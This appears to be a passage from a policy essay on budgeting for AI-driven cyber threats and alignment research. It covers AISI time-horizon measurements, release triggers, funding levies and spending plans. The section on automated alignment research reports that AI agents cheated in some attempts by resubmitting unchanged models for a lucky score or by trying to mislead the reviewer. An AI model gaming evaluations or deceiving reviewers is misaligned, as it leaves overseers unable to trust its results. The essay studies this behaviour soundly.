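Suppose the ministry has a reserve and wants a test result to trigger its release. AISI regularly measures how long a hacking task AI models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

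In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out. AISI does not yet know whether the latest models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

If the trend held, the official could choose a threshold that gives her enough time. Suppose AISI builds a harder set of tests, and her engineers think the hospitals will be in serious danger once criminals can download a model with a 40-hour horizon. Open models are four months behind, and she needs seven months. The trigger therefore has to fire three months before a closed model reaches 40 hours:

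40 / 2^(3 / 4.7) ≈ 26 hours

If she had used the eight-month doubling time from November 2025, she would have set the trigger at about 31 hours, and the filters would have arrived more than a month late. If one new model went straight from 20 hours to 50, the trigger would give her no extra time.

The existing tests couldn't support this trigger. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text), though attackers can use as many as they like. Without a limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

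Tests on the simulated networks are closer to a real attack, but nobody defends the networks and the attacker starts inside them. A model that can take over such a network might still fail against a hospital with a competent security team. In spring 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. An earlier version had been tested and had not completed both, so a trigger that applies only to newly named models could miss an important change.

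A combination of results would make a better trigger. The ministry could release a small sum when a closed model beats the simulated network with active defences that AISI is developing. It could release the rest when a second closed model does the same or attackers abroad start to use the method. Waiting for an open model to succeed would use up the whole buffer. In July, the open model GLM-5.2 stalled around the eleventh of 32 steps on the undefended company network.

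The official should also review the budget more than once a year. With a four-month gap, a dangerous ability could appear in a closed model in April and be free to download by August, long before a review the following spring. She could review the budget every three months, including in February so that any changes meet the March deadline for budget requests. Each time, she would update her estimates of the gap and the doubling time, and check which filters still work.

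### Waiting for AI to do the research

So far this budget has mostly paid for protection against attackers. A country that also funds alignment research has a new reason to wait, since AI may soon do the research for much less. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that a shortage of human researchers was holding back progress. Their AI agents did better than people on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

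In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the same approach on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obedience to hidden instructions. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests. It could then build on its own results and those of the other four. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

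The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the least progress on flattery and the most on exploiting loopholes in a task. The methods also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults that people worked on, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

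An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 paid to one researcher for eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of chips and automated checks.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. People had to submit one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

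In a more ambitious trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic sees this as an early sign that automated alignment training may soon be practical. But the tests covered only the same ten faults, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

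Somebody has to build good tests for the agents. When the agents tried to improve a single test score, the resulting method didn't carry over to other tests. Some dangerous faults are too new or rare to have a test, and some may show up only after days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that safety might therefore improve more slowly than general ability.

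Someone also has to check the results. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in some they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Even honest AI agents could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that has no clear measure of success and where human judgment is unreliable. If AI agents do this research, it could contain systematic errors that nobody notices, and researchers could wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Human researchers make such errors too, but the paper argues that AI agents' errors are likely to be harder to find. Choosing which research to fund is difficult for the same reasons,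 so a government can't safely leave that to AI agents either.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million today, with $8 million spent on running experiments and $2 million on checking them. If agents cut the cost of experiments by the same proportion as a fall from $150 to $4, running them costs about $0.2 million. The programme then costs $2.2 million, which is a good reason to postpone routine experiments. But if the agents produce ten times as many results and people have to check them all, checking costs $20 million, and the programme is short of people who can be trusted to check results rather than short of researchers.

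Governments should therefore postpone experiments that have a clear score, but keep hiring people who can design tests and judge results. They can't easily delay that hiring until research becomes cheap, because new staff need time to learn the job and agents will be producing results in the meantime.

### Who should pay

General taxation is the simplest way to fund the hospitals' defences. It also suits the reserve, which must be available even in years when AI companies do badly.

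Governments have a better case for charging developers for the tests their models make necessary. If testing costs $20 million a year and five companies release models that need it, each could pay $4 million. A charge that rose with the danger a model posed would also give companies a reason to be careful, which a flat fee would not. The companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

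A levy on AI companies has two problems. The strongest open models that AISI tested in July came from Chinese companies, and a middle-sized country can't easily charge them for models that criminals download for free. Testers might also hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. A government can reduce the second problem by fixing the levy in law and collecting it through the finance ministry, so that a company can't withhold money after a bad report.

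The Institute for Progress suggests a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI's parent body, for example with fellowships for researchers. Donations can pay for things that government rules make difficult, but donors can stop giving, so the institute still wants Congress to pay for CAISI's core work.

Charles Jones, whose model supported spending a large share of GDP, has suggested a tax on AI chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so it would be fairly easy to collect, and the revenue would grow with the industry. If half of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 went on chips, a tax of 0.1% would raise about $360 million, more than four times what the institute thinks CAISI needs. But the tax would fall equally on chips used to read hospital scans and chips used to train a dangerous model. A middle-sized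 country could tax only the chips installed there, and companies could avoid the tax by building their data centres elsewhere. The revenue would also shrink if the industry slumped, although people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

General taxes are the realistic choice for the hospital ministry. A levy or a chip tax makes more sense in the United States or China, or for a group of countries that agree on a common rate.

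### Three ways to spend $600 million

Suppose a government has $600 million to spend over three years, and AI improves sharply just before the third year. The improvement makes 70% of the government's threat-specific defences useless, but only 20% of its general capacity, such as trained staff, backups and test sites. A defence that cost $1 million counts as one unit while it works.

- Plan A spends all $600 million at once on specific defences.
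- Plan B spends $100 million a year on specific defences and another $300 million after the jump.
- Plan C spends $250 million on specific defences and $150 million on general capacity at once, and keeps $200 million in reserve for after the jump.

The table shows how many units are working each year. Late money is a reserve that buys nothing useful before the third year ends.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3, prompt money | Year 3, late money | Year 3, no jump |
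|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 180 | 180 | 600 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 460 | 160 | 300, with $300 million unspent |
| C | 400 | 400 | 395 | 195 | 400, with $200 million unspent |

Under Plan B, for instance, 60 of the 200 units survive the jump, the third year's ordinary spending adds 100, and the extra money adds 300 if it comes in time. Under Plan C, 75 specific and 120 general units survive, and the reserve adds 200.

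Added up over the three years, Plan A gives the most protection even with the jump. Waiting makes sense only if a working defence prevents more harm after the jump than before it. Let w be how many times as much harm a unit prevents in the third year as in either of the first two. If the later money is prompt, the totals are:

A: 1,200 + 180w

B: 300 + 460w

C: 800 + 395w

Plan A is best when w is below about 1.9, Plan C when it is between about 1.9 and 7.7, and Plan B when it is higher. For example, if serious attacks become five times as costly after the jump (w = 5), the government should choose Plan C.

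If the money arrives late, Plan B is worse than Plan A whatever the value of w, and Plan C beats Plan A only if w is above about 27. With an even chance of prompt money, Plan C beats Plan A only if w is at least 3.5. The speed of approval therefore matters about as much as the size of the threat. Plan B is also the most likely to be late, because it trains nobody beforehand and must then spend $300 million in a hurry.

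The size of the loss matters too. If the jump destroys only 30% of the specific defences, Plan A still has 420 units in the third year and Plan C has 495 with prompt money. Plan C is then better only if w is above about 5.3. Nobody has measured what share of hospital defences an advance like the one in April 2026 makes useless, so an official should try several values for that share.

The example overstates the value of general capacity. If a dollar spent on it protected hospitals as well as a dollar spent on filters, the government should put all $600 million into it at once, because that would give 600 units before the jump and 480 afterwards, better than any of the three plans. In practice, a trained team with nothing to install stops few attacks, and the country doesn't have enough engineers to hire. If general capacity protects only half as well per dollar, Plan C has 325 units before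 the jump and, if the money arrives promptly, 335 after it. It then beats Plan A only when w is above about 3.5.

If no jump comes, Plan A gives the most protection throughout, and critics will say that the other plans left money unspent while hospitals were exposed. Plan C gives 200 fewer units than Plan A in each of the first two years, but catches up at 600 if the government spends the reserve at the start of the third. An official who is unsure whether a jump will come can multiply w by the probability of one. If money arrives promptly, Plan C is better than Plan A when the result is above about 1.9, so at a 30% chance of a jump, w has to be more than 6.
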